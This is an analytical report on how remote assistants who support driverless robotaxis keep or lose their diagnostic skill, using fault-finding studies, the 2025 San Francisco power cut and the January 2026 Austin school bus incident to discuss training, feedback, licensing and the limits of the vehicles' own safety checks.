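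These invented numbers illustrate a different problem from skill decay. The assistant hasn't forgotten anything, and a newcomer without the habit might do better. A refresher course based on old recordings would make the problem worse. Zoox told Senator Markey that it gives its tacticians extra training when it updates their tools or expands its service area. Changes to the driving software could matter just as much, even though the assistant's screens look the same.

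### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case for expecting diagnosis to suffer under automation. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to handle abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the job, but no longer does the routine work that used to build an understanding of the plant.

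Bainbridge's argument rests on two claims about memory. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people who have never applied the theory will not understand much of it or remember it when they need it. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her time were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

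Some robotaxi and truck companies may be in a similar position. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. May Mobility strongly prefers recruits with experience of autonomous vehicles. People who have sat in a test vehicle and watched an ADS make mistakes probably start with a better understanding of how it behaves than a course could give them. Fewer such people will be available as companies take safety drivers out of their vehicles.

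Unlike a plant, a driverless car can usually stop while the assistant looks for the fault. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and worried most about processes that people have to keep stable during diagnosis, such as an aircraft in flight. Slow diagnosis of a stopped car holds up traffic, which can be serious if an ambulance is behind it, but the assistant has time to think.

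She also named an exception to her argument. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice at thinking about the process as part of their normal work. Systems that rarely need an operator to intervene may therefore require the most training. She supported her argument with other people's studies and did not measure how much skill any operator had lost. Applying it to remote assistants requires knowing how fast fault-finding skill fades and how often each assistant practises it.

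### Fault-finding after a break

Experiments on simulated process plants give some idea of how fast diagnostic skill fades. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, used a computer model of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and participants had to notice faults, find the cause and order the right repair. The simulation did not show whether a diagnosis was correct, so they had to check whether the repair had worked.

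The researchers trained 25 people from a university, mostly engineers and chemists, for about six hours. One group learned to follow set procedures, and the other learned how the parts of the system affected one another. Eight months later, 17 came back for a second test, with no practice in between except a three-minute warm-up.

| Measure | Straight after training | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
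| Faults misdiagnosed at the first attempt | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| Time to identify a fault, all participants | 101 s | 122 s |
| Time to identify a fault, procedure group | 92 s | 131 s |
| Time to identify a fault, system group | 109 s | 113 s |

The rise in misdiagnoses was not statistically significant, but with 17 people the study had at best about an even chance of detecting a real effect, so it does not rule out a real increase. The slowdown was significant, and nearly all of it came from the procedure group. Sauer and colleagues suggest that these participants may have used the extra time to consult the fault-finding guide that everyone had, but they did not record who used it.

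This loss is milder than the pilot studies would suggest. After eight months, the participants even controlled the system better and scored higher on a test of how it worked. Taking the same test after the first session may have prompted them to think about the hardest faults.

Unfamiliarity with a fault impaired diagnosis more than the break did. Across both sessions, participants' first diagnosis was wrong for 22.5% of the faults they had never met in training, compared with 8.8% of those they had practised. Since they still got most of the new faults right, practice on familiar faults may help with unfamiliar ones, although all the new faults in this comparison were of the same general types as the practised ones.

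A later experiment found much worse diagnosis after much shorter breaks. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010) trained 40 technical students on the same simulation for a little over three hours. One group drilled the steps for each fault. Another alternated between controlling the system and finding faults, and a third did the same with added situation awareness exercises. The table gives the percentage of wrong diagnoses.

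| Training | Type of fault | Straight after training | After 2 weeks | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Practised | 21.5% | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| Drill | New | 46.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Alternating tasks | Practised | 40.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Alternating tasks | New | 38.5% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Alternating tasks and awareness | Practised | 50.0% | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Alternating tasks and awareness | New | 53.6% | 52.4% | 35.7% |

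Right after drilling, students did much better on the faults they had practised than on new ones, but two weeks later this advantage was gone. They had a manual throughout. For a remote assistant, the equivalent would be a type of request that came up in training and then not again for a while.

The recovery at six weeks is harder to explain, since people do not remember more by waiting longer. The test at two weeks gave the students practice. Burkolter and colleagues speculate that students who felt they were forgetting the task turned their attention to diagnosis, where the manual could help them. Control of the system got worse over the same four weeks. The sessions also used different sets of faults, some of which may have been easier.

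No participant in either experiment was a working operator, and a few hours of training cannot produce the knowledge that comes from years in a job. Still, the results suggest that a gap of weeks can matter for something learned recently and briefly, and that people who understand a system may stay quicker at finding faults than people who memorised a procedure. How long a remote assistant goes without diagnosing a stuck vehicle depends on the kinds of request they receive.

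### The gap between one encounter and the next

Suppose an assistant handles *w* requests a week and one type of problem makes up a share *s* of them. On average, the assistant meets that type *w* × *s* times a week, so

*average gap in weeks = 1 ÷ (w × s)*

With 200 requests a week, a problem that accounts for 0.5% of them comes up once a week, and one that accounts for 0.01% comes up once every 50 weeks.

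Fleet size does not appear in the formula. If a company doubles its fleet and nothing else changes, each type of problem occurs twice as often, but the company also needs twice as many assistants, so each assistant handles each type as often as before. This holds as long as staffing follows workload, which the companies say it does. McNamara expects Waymo's staffing to change with its request rate. Zoox monitors how busy its tacticians are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or takes robotaxis out of service.

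The formula also qualifies Bainbridge's argument, because removing easy work does not by itself reduce practice on hard work. When engineers teach an ADS to handle an easy problem, those requests disappear and hard ones make up a larger share of the rest. If the company then cuts staff to match, each assistant sees hard cases more often than before. If it keeps everyone on, each assistant handles fewer requests but just as many hard ones. Practice on a hard problem declines when the ADS gets better at that problem, or when the company's staff grows faster than the number of times the problem occurs.

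Bainbridge could reply that the easy cases were useful too, because assistants learned from them how the ADS behaves. The high success rate on new faults in Sauer's experiment gives this reply some support.

### Motional's changing mix

Motional is the only company that gave Markey figures on the types of request. According to its letter, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 involved helping a vehicle past an unusual static obstacle. By 2026, after its vehicles got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, that share had fallen to about 6%.

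For an assistant who handles 100 requests a week, an assumed figure, static obstacles fall from 90 a week to 6, while other requests rise from 10 to 94. Six a week is still more than one per working day, so assistants would hardly forget how to deal with static obstacles. The new mix has probably given them more varied practice in diagnosis.

The gain is smaller if the other requests take longer than obstacle requests, because each assistant can then handle fewer of them. If an obstacle request takes 30 seconds and any other request takes 90, the average would have risen from 36 seconds to 86, and the same working time would cover 42 requests instead of 100. About 39 of those 42 would be requests about something other than an obstacle, which is four times as many as in 2022 instead of nine times.

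Motional did not publish the total number of requests, so readers cannot tell from the shares whether any other type became more common in absolute terms. If the other types had stayed at the same rate per mile, total requests per mile would have fallen by 89%, and those for static obstacles by more than 99%. The company also did not break down the 94%. If it consists of a few common types, each assistant knows them well. If it were spread evenly over 200 types, an assistant with 94 such requests a week would meet each type about once every two weeks, and the rarest types in a real fleet would come up much less often.

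Motional's method of improving its software may shift the mix of problems in this direction. The company trains the software on paths that people have reviewed, so that its vehicles need less help in future. The problems that assistants solve most often also supply the most data, so they will probably disappear first. Many problems would remain, but each would occur too rarely for either the software or the assistant to learn from it quickly.

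### One event in a million miles

An assistant could go more than a year without seeing a rare problem. If the problem occurred once per million miles, Waymo's fleet would encounter it about four times a week, based on the roughly 4 million miles a week it drove in February 2026. Keeping about 70 assistants on duty around the clock would require 70 × 168 ÷ 40 = 294 people working 40-hour weeks, ignoring holidays and sick leave. If any of them could receive the request, each would get one about every 74 weeks on average. The problem's rate and the number of assistants are both assumed.

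| Assumed situation | Events per week | People who share them | Average gap per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million miles a week, all assistants | 4 | 294 | 74 weeks |
| Twice the miles and twice the staff | 8 | 588 | 74 weeks |
| Twice the miles, same staff | 8 | 294 | 37 weeks |
| 4 million miles, but the ADS now handles nine out of ten such events | 0.4 | 294 | 14 years |
| 4 million miles, specialist team only | 4 | 30 | 7.5 weeks |

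The average gap of 74 weeks is about twice the longest break in the two fault-finding experiments. If the events come at random, about half of the assistants would see none in a given year, and a quarter would see none in two years. A few would see two or three in a year, and their colleagues might reasonably ask them for advice.

The fourth row shows the irony Bainbridge described. The better the ADS handles a problem, the less prepared an assistant is to step in when the ADS fails. The fleet still benefits, because assistants have a tenth as many events to mishandle.

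### What a specialist team changes

A company can shorten the gap by sending all the rare cases to a few people. Waymo does this with its Event Response Team, but has not published the team's size. If it had 30 members, each would handle the one-in-a-million event every seven or eight weeks, while the other 264 assistants would never see it.

This clearly improves the handling of the event itself, but it leaves front-line assistants with less practice at recognising unusual problems. Someone or something still has to recognise that a case belongs with the specialists, and that is part of diagnosing it. At Waymo, software normally does this by matching each request to a person with the right certificate. But an ADS that misinterprets a scene may also put the request in the wrong category. It might, for example, send a front-line assistant a request to confirm a lane closure when the cones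 and vehicles ahead belong to a crime scene, which front-line assistants never see.

Replacing the team's members is also difficult. McNamara calls them the most senior and experienced assistants, which suggests that Waymo promotes them from the front line. If so, new members have years of experience but none with the cases they are about to handle, much like Bainbridge's second generation of plant operators. Waymo gives them specialised training, and working beside experienced colleagues should help.

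The team's work may also involve less diagnosis than its seniority implies. Members talk to riders and police officers, collect data for official reports and arrange tow trucks. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo car was in the way of an ambulance at the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer in contact with the company took nearly a minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a car park. Helping someone on the street do this requires clear communication and a good memory for the procedure, but not working out why the car stopped.

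### Practice without feedback

Without feedback, an assistant can meet the same problem every week and not get better at diagnosing it. Bainbridge held that working knowledge grows only with feedback, and a systematic review of 58 studies offers some support. Its lead researcher, Marina Klostermann, said in a summary by Ruhr University Bochum (2022) that feedback during initial training helps people learn and retain complex cognitive skills.

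Remote assistants get little feedback from the requests themselves. The ADS resolves most of Waymo's requests before anyone answers, and it can reject or delay the answers it does receive. Even when it accepts an answer, that doesn't confirm the assistant's diagnosis. In the steam example, an assistant might identify the steam as harmless and see the car drive on, when the ADS had been waiting for a cyclist who had just left the lane. The assistant would then become more confident in a wrong explanation.

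| How the request ends | What the assistant can learn about the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The car moves before the assistant answers | That it did not need help, but seldom why it had stopped |
| The car accepts the answer and drives on | That the answer did no obvious harm, but the hypothesis may still be wrong |
| The car rejects the answer | That something did not fit, perhaps because the scene had changed |
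| The car accepts the answer and stops again further on | That the first hypothesis was probably wrong or incomplete, if the same assistant gets the second request |

The last row would be the most instructive, but Waymo's assistants return to a common pool after each request, so a colleague may well receive the next one. Participants in Sauer's experiment also received no explicit feedback, but they stayed with the same system and could see whether the oxygen level recovered.

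Companies could supply the missing feedback from their records, since they log every session and their engineers can often establish what the ADS had detected. Waymo's team leads already review a sample of cases with each assistant every month. For diagnosis, telling assistants what actually caused the stop would be useful, including when they gave an acceptable answer for the wrong reason.

### One power cut, many assistants

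The formula for the average gap assumes problems come up one at a time, but a citywide event reaches many assistants at once and may not recur for years. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent so many requests for confirmation that the assistants fell behind.

Suppose that one crossing in ten led to a request that someone answered. The 70 assistants on duty would have handled 10 each, and the other 224 of the assumed 294 would have handled none, so the average of two or three per person is misleading. Even the assistants who answered requests that evening would be poorly prepared for the next power cut, because they would then face the same long gap as everyone else.

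Each request was easy to diagnose because the ADS had already detected that the lights were out and was requesting confirmation that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was harder to recognise that a large part of the city was affected and that the checks themselves were holding up traffic. An assistant who sees one junction for a few seconds and then a different car's junction cannot easily notice this.

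Some cars were also blocking each other. According to a commentary published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, clearing such a jam can require moving the cars in a particular order. That is difficult when the ADS and the remote assistants treat every car as a separate case. An assistant could diagnose one car correctly and tell it to proceed, but it would stay stuck if the robotaxi in front was still waiting for an assistant's answer.

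The specialists would have been under pressure as well. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 city hearing, says people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on its first-responder hotline. On a team of 30, about seven people would be on duty at any time. If they had coordinated every retrieval, each would have handled nine in one day, more than a year's worth of the one-in-a-million events in the earlier example.

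SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since Waymo reported only 829 cars in the area.

Waymo's new alert and its marking of blacked-out areas move much of the diagnosis away from the assistants. A separate group of incident managers, on duty around the clock, coordinates the company's response to a crisis. These changes should prevent a repeat of the backlog, but assistants will also see fewer dark junctions in ordinary weeks, and the requests they get in the next power cut will come from cars that could not proceed even with the extra information.

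Other emergencies may have little in common with a power cut. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on autonomous vehicle safety, argued in Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block streets with rubble and disconnect some of the cars, all within a minute. Assistants who answered requests about dark traffic lights in December 2025 would recognise only the first of those problems.

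## What happens when the assistant gives a wrong answer

An assistant who sees a type of problem once in 74 weeks may well misjudge it. The companies' strongest reply is that such a mistake should delay the vehicle without endangering anyone, because the ADS keeps driving, checks each suggestion and rejects the unsafe ones. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them gave some version of this assurance.

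Motional told Markey that its ADS will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the assistant suggests. Nuro designed its system to override any input that could create a safety risk. McNamara wrote that Waymo's ADS is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", and that Waymo validates this in every software release.

If these checks work, an assistant whose judgement has faded would mainly cause delays. Cars would wait longer for answers, reject more of them and need more visits from roadside staff. Delays can also be harmful, because a stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance, as one did at the Austin shooting that Axios reported. But a car that acts on bad advice is a more direct danger, and in at least one case the ADS did not reject a wrong answer.

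### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms on the driver's side, which faces the oncoming lanes. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

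The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened next, partly from video. Its preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. An empty Waymo car, heading east in the left through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
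2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the right-hand eastbound lane.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The NTSB says only that the second and third steps both came after the Waymo car had stopped, so their order is uncertain. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. That is plausible, but the NTSB has not said so.

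The car was obeying the law by waiting, and the assistant's answer ended that wait. If nobody had replied, the car might have stayed where it was until the bus moved off, which would have caused a short delay.

It is not certain that the car would have waited, though. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars had repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then driven on too early. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a software release that changed how the ADS predicts other road users' behaviour. The ADS could determine that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. The filing does not mention remote assistants. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

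### What investigators have found since

The NTSB has not announced a probable cause. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings, and the article itself reports that the investigation is continuing.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that opening an inquiry is not a finding, and reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

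Press accounts of the inquiry do not say how many of the later incidents involved an assistant. If most did, the software fix may have worked, and the assistants' answers may be the problem. If few did, the Austin case is an exception, and the ADS is still passing buses without input from an assistant.

### Why the assistant may have answered "No"

The NTSB has published the question and the answer, but not the pictures on the assistant's screen or the assistant's account, so several explanations are still possible.

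| Possible cause | What supports it | What counts against it or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor view | The car faced east soon after sunrise on a clear day, so there may have been glare | The NTSB mentions daylight and clear weather but no glare |
| Outdated picture | Every video link has some delay | Waymo's median one-way delay from US centres is about 150 ms, and the arms were still out after the answer |
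| Other cars passing | Four cars had apparently passed the bus before the answer | Nobody has said whether the assistant noticed them |
| Wording of the question | It asked two things at once | The NTSB does not say what other answers the assistant could choose |
| Missing knowledge | Nobody has published the assistant's training record | The question was about what was visible, not what the law required |
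| Momentary lapse | Anyone can misread a picture or click the wrong button | The assistant's workload, hours and response time are unknown |
| Skill decay | Nothing published so far | There are no earlier scores, and no date for the assistant's last bus question |

The wording and the passing cars have the most support, because both are documented. That does not prove that either influenced the assistant.

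The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. Two separate questions would have made some mistakes easier to catch. For example, if the ADS had already classified the vehicle it stopped for as a school bus with high confidence, it could have queried an answer that contradicted this.

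Other drivers' behaviour is a useful clue in most street scenes but a poor one near school buses, where passing traffic makes it look as if the children have finished boarding. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey that put illegal school bus passings at about 39.3 million in a year. The Austin school district alone has reported thousands of violations in one school year. Officials say human drivers committed the vast majority of these, so an assistant who relied on the other cars would have been copying a common offence.

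The assistant may also have had a poor view. Flashing lights can look dark in a frozen or stuttering picture, although an extended stop arm should still be visible. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo and the school district have been testing the buses' lighting patterns, which suggests that Waymo considers the lights hard to read in some conditions. The view also depends on the car's position. The car was coming from the opposite direction, and other cars were using a lane between it and the bus. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) wrongly places the car behind the bus.

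Skill decay is the explanation with the least support. Waymo could check its own records for a general pattern of decay, because school holidays interrupt assistants' practice with school bus questions. If the same assistants made more mistakes on these questions in the first week of autumn term than in the last week before summer, and recovered within days, decay would be a reasonable explanation. Waymo would also have to rule out software changes over the summer.

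### The argument about overseas staff

Markey's office considers Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines risky because the delay is longer and these assistants need only a local driving licence. It also asks whether the assistant in the Austin case held a US licence and had a slow connection.

The assistant was in Michigan, at one of the centres with the shorter delay, so the case does not support the argument against overseas staff. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, but Waymo has not published error rates for any centre, and one mistake in Michigan is not enough to judge whether overseas staff are more or less accurate.

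### Checking a path and checking a meaning

McNamara's assurance about unsafe paths held in Austin in the narrow sense that the lane past the bus was clear and the car hit nothing. In its recall filing, Waymo similarly said that in the earlier incidents, the sensors that detect people and help avoid collisions were fully functional as the cars passed the buses. It also acknowledged that passing a stopped school bus can be riskier than waiting.

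A clear lane is not enough, because a child can step into it too late for any car to stop. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and was hit by a Waymo car. Waymo reported minor injuries to the regulator (NHTSA, 2026). The company says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, Shepardson reports. Nothing published connects a remote assistant with the collision. The collision shows how little warning a car may get when a large vehicle hides a child, which is the danger that school bus laws are meant to reduce.

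An ADS can check a suggested path against the objects its own sensors detect. An answer about what something means is much harder to check, because the ADS sends the question when its own interpretation is uncertain and so has little to compare the answer with.

Suppose Waymo cars send a question about each of 1,000 school buses with active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. If the ADS accepts every answer, about ten cars pass a bus illegally. Now suppose the ADS moves only when its own reading also indicates that the signals are off, and that reading is wrong for 5% of the buses. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected number of illegal passes falls to 0.5.

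That 5% is probably too optimistic, because the cars send questions about the buses that are hard for them to interpret. If the ADS misreads half of these, its check only reduces ten illegal passes to five. The check would probably prevent fewer than five, because the assistant and the ADS depend on some of the same cameras, and glare could cause both to make the same error. All these figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for any question the ADS sends because its confidence is low.

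Roadworks create the same difficulty, because a lane can be physically open but closed to traffic. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that, according to NHTSA, could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The recall summary does not mention assistants, but an assistant who names the wrong lane when asked about cones could cause a similar mistake.

The companies' reply is therefore more convincing for skills that remote assistants hardly use, such as placing a vehicle accurately, than for the judgement they exercise on every shift. If an assistant's situation awareness declines, the ADS may still reject a path that would hit a cyclist, but it will be less able to detect that the assistant has misread a bus, a police officer or a row of cones.

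### Advice that overrides a detection

Some advice can also weaken the path check. Suppose a car has stopped because it detected an object on the road, and the assistant tells it that the area is safe to drive through. To follow this advice, the ADS has to disregard the object, which Shi and colleagues warn may compromise its ability to avoid a collision. This does no harm if the object is an empty bag, but if the assistant is wrong, the car no longer stops for a hazard it had detected.

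Shi and colleagues treat this as a case of leaving the operational design domain. They require the assistant to keep monitoring the vehicle outside that domain but consider monitoring optional inside it.

The Austin car was on an ordinary city street in clear weather, so it was probably inside its domain, and their rule would not have required anyone to watch it pass the bus. An assistant who kept watching might have noticed the stop arms as the car drew closer, but could also have kept believing the first answer.

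Waymo's assistants normally return to the common pool once a car proceeds, which does not fit a duty to monitor. Either Waymo keeps their advice within the design domain, or it relies on the ADS outside that domain. Outsiders cannot tell which, because McNamara declined to give Markey details of the system's boundaries. May Mobility's assistants can approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but those choices do not necessarily take the vehicle outside its design domain.

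Monitoring would also change the skills the assistant needs. A car moving at 10 mph travels 5.8 metres during a 300 ms round-trip delay and a one-second human reaction, before it starts to brake, so the assistant would have to anticipate trouble and act before it became obvious. Someone who spends most shifts answering closed questions gets little practice at doing this.

### Waymo's crash record

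Waymo's best evidence that wrong answers rarely lead to serious harm is its overall crash record. McNamara reports that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, Waymo's ADS, the Waymo Driver, had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That low total should include any such crashes that followed bad advice, so wrong answers cannot have caused many of them.

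The record covers the whole service, including the sensors, the software, the choice of roads and the assistants, so it doesn't isolate the assistants' contribution. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had ten, one of them caused by an assistant's wrong answer. If the assistants' judgement then declined and the number of crashes caused by wrong answers doubled to two, the total would rise to 11, and the reduction would fall only from 90% to 89%.

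The comparison with human drivers also can't show how the cars would perform without assistants, or with better ones. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many answers of each type the assistants gave, what share were wrong and what each car did next.

Markey asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that there had been none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla, which has reported five crashes under remote driving, left the question out of its published reply. Zoox pointed to its crash reports to NHTSA, which it says would include any role its tacticians played. Crash reports alone would not cover a case like the one in Austin, where the assistant gave a wrong answer, the car followed it and nobody was hurt.

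## What training and licensing keep in practice

Waymo says its software sends requests only to people certified to answer them, so the assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin would have been certified for that type of question. A certificate shows that someone met a standard on the day of a test. Whether they still meet it depends on what they have practised since, in live requests or in training.

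### What the companies have people practise

According to McNamara, the training for these certificates includes lessons, observation of experienced colleagues, simulations, supervised work on live requests and an evaluation by an instructor. The only training he describes that involves controlling a vehicle is the Event Response Team's practice with its 2 mph tool.

The simulations replay real recorded events. Trainees practice situation awareness whenever they have to find the relevant things in the scene, but they practice diagnosis only if they also have to explain why the car stopped. McNamara doesn't say whether Waymo asks for that explanation. Unlike most live requests, a replay can come with feedback on whether the explanation was right.

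Replays can also share rare cases across a team. Waymo's *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), which covered a fleet of 52 cars, describes a three-week course followed by continuing training. Teams met daily with their shift manager and watched recordings of difficult cases from that day or week, so that people could study situations they had not met themselves. If today's assistants reviewed every one-in-a-million event in the earlier example, each would see about four a week instead of one every 74 weeks. Watching a colleague's case is weaker practice than deciding under time pressure, but far better than none. McNamara's letter doesn't mention team reviews or daily meetings, so Waymo may no longer hold them.

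The same 2018 document lists weekly emergency drills for the agents who talked to passengers but none for the specialists who advised the cars. The specialists' initial course did include collision alerts and a simulation of passing a complex case to someone else.

Waymo now gives every assistant monthly coaching based on a sample of their cases, and "recertification training" every six months. McNamara does not explain whether assistants retake the original tests, which could show that a skill had faded, or only attend a course, which may restore the skill without revealing the loss. An assistant who makes a mistake loses the certificate at once and must complete remedial training before returning to live work.

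May Mobility builds new exercises from its staff's mistakes. Managers search a database for past sessions that an agent could have handled better, turn the event into a simulation and counsel the agent individually. This directs practice to the judgements people get wrong, but it can't cover a problem that no one has met yet, or a mistake that no one noticed because the vehicle drove on without trouble. New agents must also pass simulator tests scored against a standard rubric, then work under supervision with live vehicles, off public roads at first and then on them.

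Motional's initial programme takes about 60 days and combines classroom teaching, closed-course practice and supervised work. The company does not say in its letter whether trainees drive on the closed course or advise a car that is driving itself. It also provides regular training on new situations but does not say how often.

At Tesla, operators train in the classroom and behind the wheel, then work through simulated versions of real cases until a team lead approves them. Tesla then audits randomly chosen help requests. If an audit reveals a gap in an operator's knowledge, Tesla takes that operator off active duty for coaching. Steakley mentions no regular practice in remote driving after the initial course, although Tesla's operators are likely to use this skill least.

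The companies do not sort their training by skill, so the entries below are inferences from short descriptions.

| Measure | Vehicle-control skill | Situation awareness | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's replays of recorded events | No | Yes | If the assistant has to explain the stop |
| Waymo's monthly coaching | No | On the sampled cases | On the sampled cases |
| Waymo's six-monthly recertification | No | Probably | Depends on whether it includes unusual faults |
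| May Mobility's simulations of past mistakes | No | Yes | Yes, for mistakes that managers found |
| Motional's 60-day programme | Possibly, on the closed course | Yes | Probably |
| Tesla's behind-the-wheel training | Yes, before starting the job | Yes | Little |
| Tesla's audits of help requests | No, because they only check past work | Checked, not practised | Checked, not practised |

### What correctness and handling time can miss

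Waymo's two measures of its assistants are sensible for everyday work, but an average of either could hide a serious decline in how they handle rare cases.

Suppose an assistant answers 200 requests a week and one type of problem accounts for 0.1% of them, or one every five weeks. If the assistant's accuracy on that type fell from 90% to 60%, their overall accuracy would drop by 0.03 percentage points. A team lead who reviewed 20 random cases a month would have about a 2% chance of seeing one of these problems in a given month, and about a 21% chance over a year. Handling time might even improve, because someone who mistakes a rare problem for a familiar one will answer quickly.

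Waymo could detect such a decline by pooling its reviews. Reviewing 20 cases a month for each of the 294 assistants assumed earlier would cover 70,560 cases a year, including about 70 of the rare type. Sorting those 70 by how long each assistant had gone without meeting the problem would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60%, but not a small one. Waymo could also add recorded rare cases to the six-monthly recertification, so that assistants would meet each included problem at least every 26 weeks.

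The certificates may be too broad for this. If the retests on lane closures use only ordinary roadworks, an assistant could pass every one and still miss the crime scene in the earlier example.

Motional counts successfully completed sessions and measures the time taken to connect and resolve a request. These measures have a different weakness, because an agent who glances at the vehicle's proposed plan and approves it will score well on both whenever the plan is good. To find out whether agents still examine the plans, Motional would have to mix in some recorded cases with bad plans.

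Interiano describes a more thorough response at Aurora, which investigates what caused an individual mistake and may change its tools or procedures as a result. Retraining the remote assistant would not help much if, for example, the mistake happened because two questions had been combined into one.

### What a driving licence proves

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that remote assistants should generally hold a US driving licence because they influence how vehicles behave on US roads. It says that a licence shows they have passed an exam on the rules of those roads, and that a foreign licence is no substitute because the rules differ.

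McNamara replies that Waymo teaches local road rules to its assistants in the Philippines, requires them to have a clean driving record and keeps checking that their Philippine licences are valid. Applicants must also pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition.

The dispute does not separate three things that a licence might prove: knowledge of the rules, driving experience and current practice. Markey's requirement would exclude someone in the Philippines who drives to work every day. That person has experience and current practice, but knows Texas law only if Waymo has taught it. The requirement would admit someone in Michigan who gave up driving ten years ago, if their licence is still valid. That person has experience but no current practice, and learned the traffic law of a different state from the one where the car is stuck.

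All of Motional's agents have US licences except a limited number who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office calls this markedly different from Waymo's policy. Motional's exception covers fewer agents, and it gives people jobs that a strict licence rule would deny them. But an agent who has never been able to drive has less road experience than a Philippine driver, and must also have learned US rules without passing a US driving test.

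If the concern is whether operators know the rules, a written test on the law of each city served would address it more directly than a licence. The company could give the same test in Michigan, Las Vegas and the Philippines, and repeat it when the law changed. But a licence also helps with screening, and Aurora requires one partly so that it can check applicants' driving records and reject those with serious offences.

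None of the companies has published evidence that licensed assistants answer more accurately. Waymo could compare its US and Philippine staff, but only on the same types of request, because the US centres also handle the hardest cases.

### Driving experience as a source of judgement

Experience on the road probably improves situation awareness, especially the ability to predict what others will do. In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (2016), David Crundall stopped driving videos just before a hazard developed and asked people what would happen next, a method based on SAGAT. Experienced drivers did better than novices in all three experiments. A remote assistant needs much the same ability to realise that the police officer at the crossroads is about to release the cross traffic.

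Studies of reaction time have given less consistent results. Sagberg and Bjørnskau (2006), in *Hazard perception and driving experience among novice drivers*, compared drivers licensed for one, five or nine months with experienced drivers and found only small differences overall in how quickly the groups responded to filmed hazards. One possible reason is that reaction time also depends on how dangerous something has to look before a person presses the button, and experienced drivers may be less easily alarmed.

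Experienced people can also still learn, as Horswill and colleagues (2013) found for drivers in *Even highly experienced drivers benefit from a brief hazard perception training intervention*.

These studies support hiring people who have driven a lot, but they do not show that an assistant has to keep driving, because none of them tested people who had stopped. The participants also watched traffic from a driver's position, whereas an assistant often has to start with a stationary car and several camera images. Driving experience also helps little with diagnosis.

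Some companies, including Tesla, currently look for applicants who have worked in ride-hailing or have other in-vehicle experience. If driverless fleets replace more of those jobs, fewer applicants will have spent years watching traffic at work. Those without that experience will need fuller initial training than a refresher course designed for former drivers.

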